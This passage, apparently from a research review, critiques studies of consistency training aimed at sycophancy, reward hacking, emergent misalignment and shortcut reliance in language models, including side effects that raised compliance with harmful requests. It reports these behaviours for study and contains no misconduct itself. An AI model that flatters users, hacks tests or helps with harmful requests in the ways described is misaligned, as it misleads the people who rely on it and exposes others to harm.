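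The five methods raised sycophancy by about 4.1 points on average across five models with almost equal numbers of runs. The base Llama model's 19.8-point increase accounts for 4.0 of those points, and the other four models averaged an increase of about 0.2. Two of those four, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear from their names to be base models. If a lack of preference training caused Llama's increase, these two should have become more sycophantic too, which would have raised the four-model average unless decreases in the other models offset it. Something particular to Llama-3.1-8B could explain the result equally well.

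### Why some faults might fade and others set

Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of consistency training on a fault depends on how stable the fault is. A model can hack a test in many ways, such as by guessing the test cases or repeating a question to raise a count, but sycophantic answers in their experiments followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise. Training on the model's typical answers would then weaken test hacking and strengthen sycophancy.

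A simplified example shows how this could work when two faults are equally common. Suppose one model hacks in 76% of its answers, in ten equally likely ways, and gives the same honest answer in the other 24%. A second model agrees with the user in 76% of its answers, always in the same words, and corrects the user in the other 24%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, as self-confidence does, raises each answer's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, which favours probable answers. Treating each answer as a single draw gives these rates in the training targets.

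| Fault | Original rate | Temperature 0.7 | Most probable answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different hacks | 76% | 66% | 0% |
| One form of agreement | 76% | 84% | 100% |

The model usually hacks, but each hack has a probability of only 7.6%, so the honest answer is still the most probable single answer. Agreement does not have this weakness.

The example also exposes a problem with the account. The control used only the most probable tokens, so it should have strengthened a stable fault the most, yet average sycophancy stayed almost unchanged. Part of the effect may be hidden because models that were already fully sycophantic could not get worse, but the authors attribute the difference to selection rather than stability.

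Their direct evidence for stability comes from comparing the answers of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model on identical prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this measures how much two models differ, not how much one model varies across prompts. The tasks could also explain the gap, since the sycophancy examples were all similar arithmetic problems, while reward-hacking tasks leave far more freedom in how to answer.

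In the larger, 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking fell in none of ten runs and rose by an average of 23.0 points. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points, and reliance on the restaurant-review shortcut fell in nine, by 25.5 points. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable, but they proposed this after seeing the results. The ten runs for each fault came from two model organisms, each with one seed, so they are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

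*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) supports a similar distinction in a study of models trained on the majority vote among their own answers. Held-out problems whose majority answer was initially wrong gained a correct majority about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. The proposed explanation is that errors specific to individual prompts average out across training. Errors that many prompts share, such as a widely held misconception, should instead accumulate. A shortcut that causes the same error on every prompt containing its cue produces shared errors, so training on the majority vote should not average them out.

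### Reconciling the sycophancy results

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy in every Gemma model they tested. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary released models that usually answered clean prompts without sycophancy, so copying those answers spread good behaviour. The model organisms were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues had warned that their methods could train a model to be consistently unsafe.

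This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit sycophancy well. If a clean arithmetic problem doesn't include the user's answer, the model has nothing to agree with. Its response can still contain needless praise, but if the arithmetic is right, copying that response should help the model correct a user who is wrong. The team tested problems without a user's answer separately, and the explanation would be stronger if the organisms also did badly on those.

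The two studies also implemented the methods differently. Irpan and colleagues kept the original model as a fixed reference for both methods. Africa and Mani describe recomputing the clean reference at each training step, apparently from the model being trained, so the reference can drift as the model's behaviour on clean prompts changes. Their version of BCT also matched token probabilities only over the ending that the two prompts share. These differences may help explain why Africa and Mani's MMLU scores were close to chance, whereas Irpan and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy with BCT.

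In later work supervised by Africa, Gautam and colleagues used ACT and related methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary instruction-tuned models. The models' scores on samples of MMLU and a conversation benchmark barely changed. These results agree with those of Irpan and colleagues, so a good starting model and a fixed reference seem to matter, though no experiment has varied the two separately.

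### Side effects on harmful requests

Consistency training can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Africa and Mani tested their models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests scored from 0 for no useful help to 1 for full compliance. The average score rose from 0.003 after they planted the fault to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. In one appendix, they read the scale backwards and describe the rise as restored safety. They count 46.5% of runs there as improving on both the planted fault and StrongREJECT, but those runs reduced the fault while making the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

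Some of this rise may come from models recovering their ability to give useful answers. A model that has just learned to give short answers to arithmetic problems may score near zero on StrongREJECT because its answers are useless, even if it never refuses. Training it on longer, ordinary answers could then raise the score without making it refuse less. Measuring each model before the team planted a fault would show whether 0.113 is unusually high.

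Training on self-generated answers can have this effect without any consistency method. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B on their own answers to 20 prompts, with the word "Excellent" as feedback. Harmful compliance increased in all but one set-up, even when half or three-quarters of the prompts were harmless questions, such as how many days a leap year has. The increase was smaller with these mixed prompts than with only harmful ones.

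Consistency training can have side effects even when its targets are good. After Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm under repeated rejection, its compliance with harmful requests on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a frustrated user but is harmful when the model should refuse. Training the same model against sycophancy by matching its MLP activations also raised its average frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91 on a ten-point scale.
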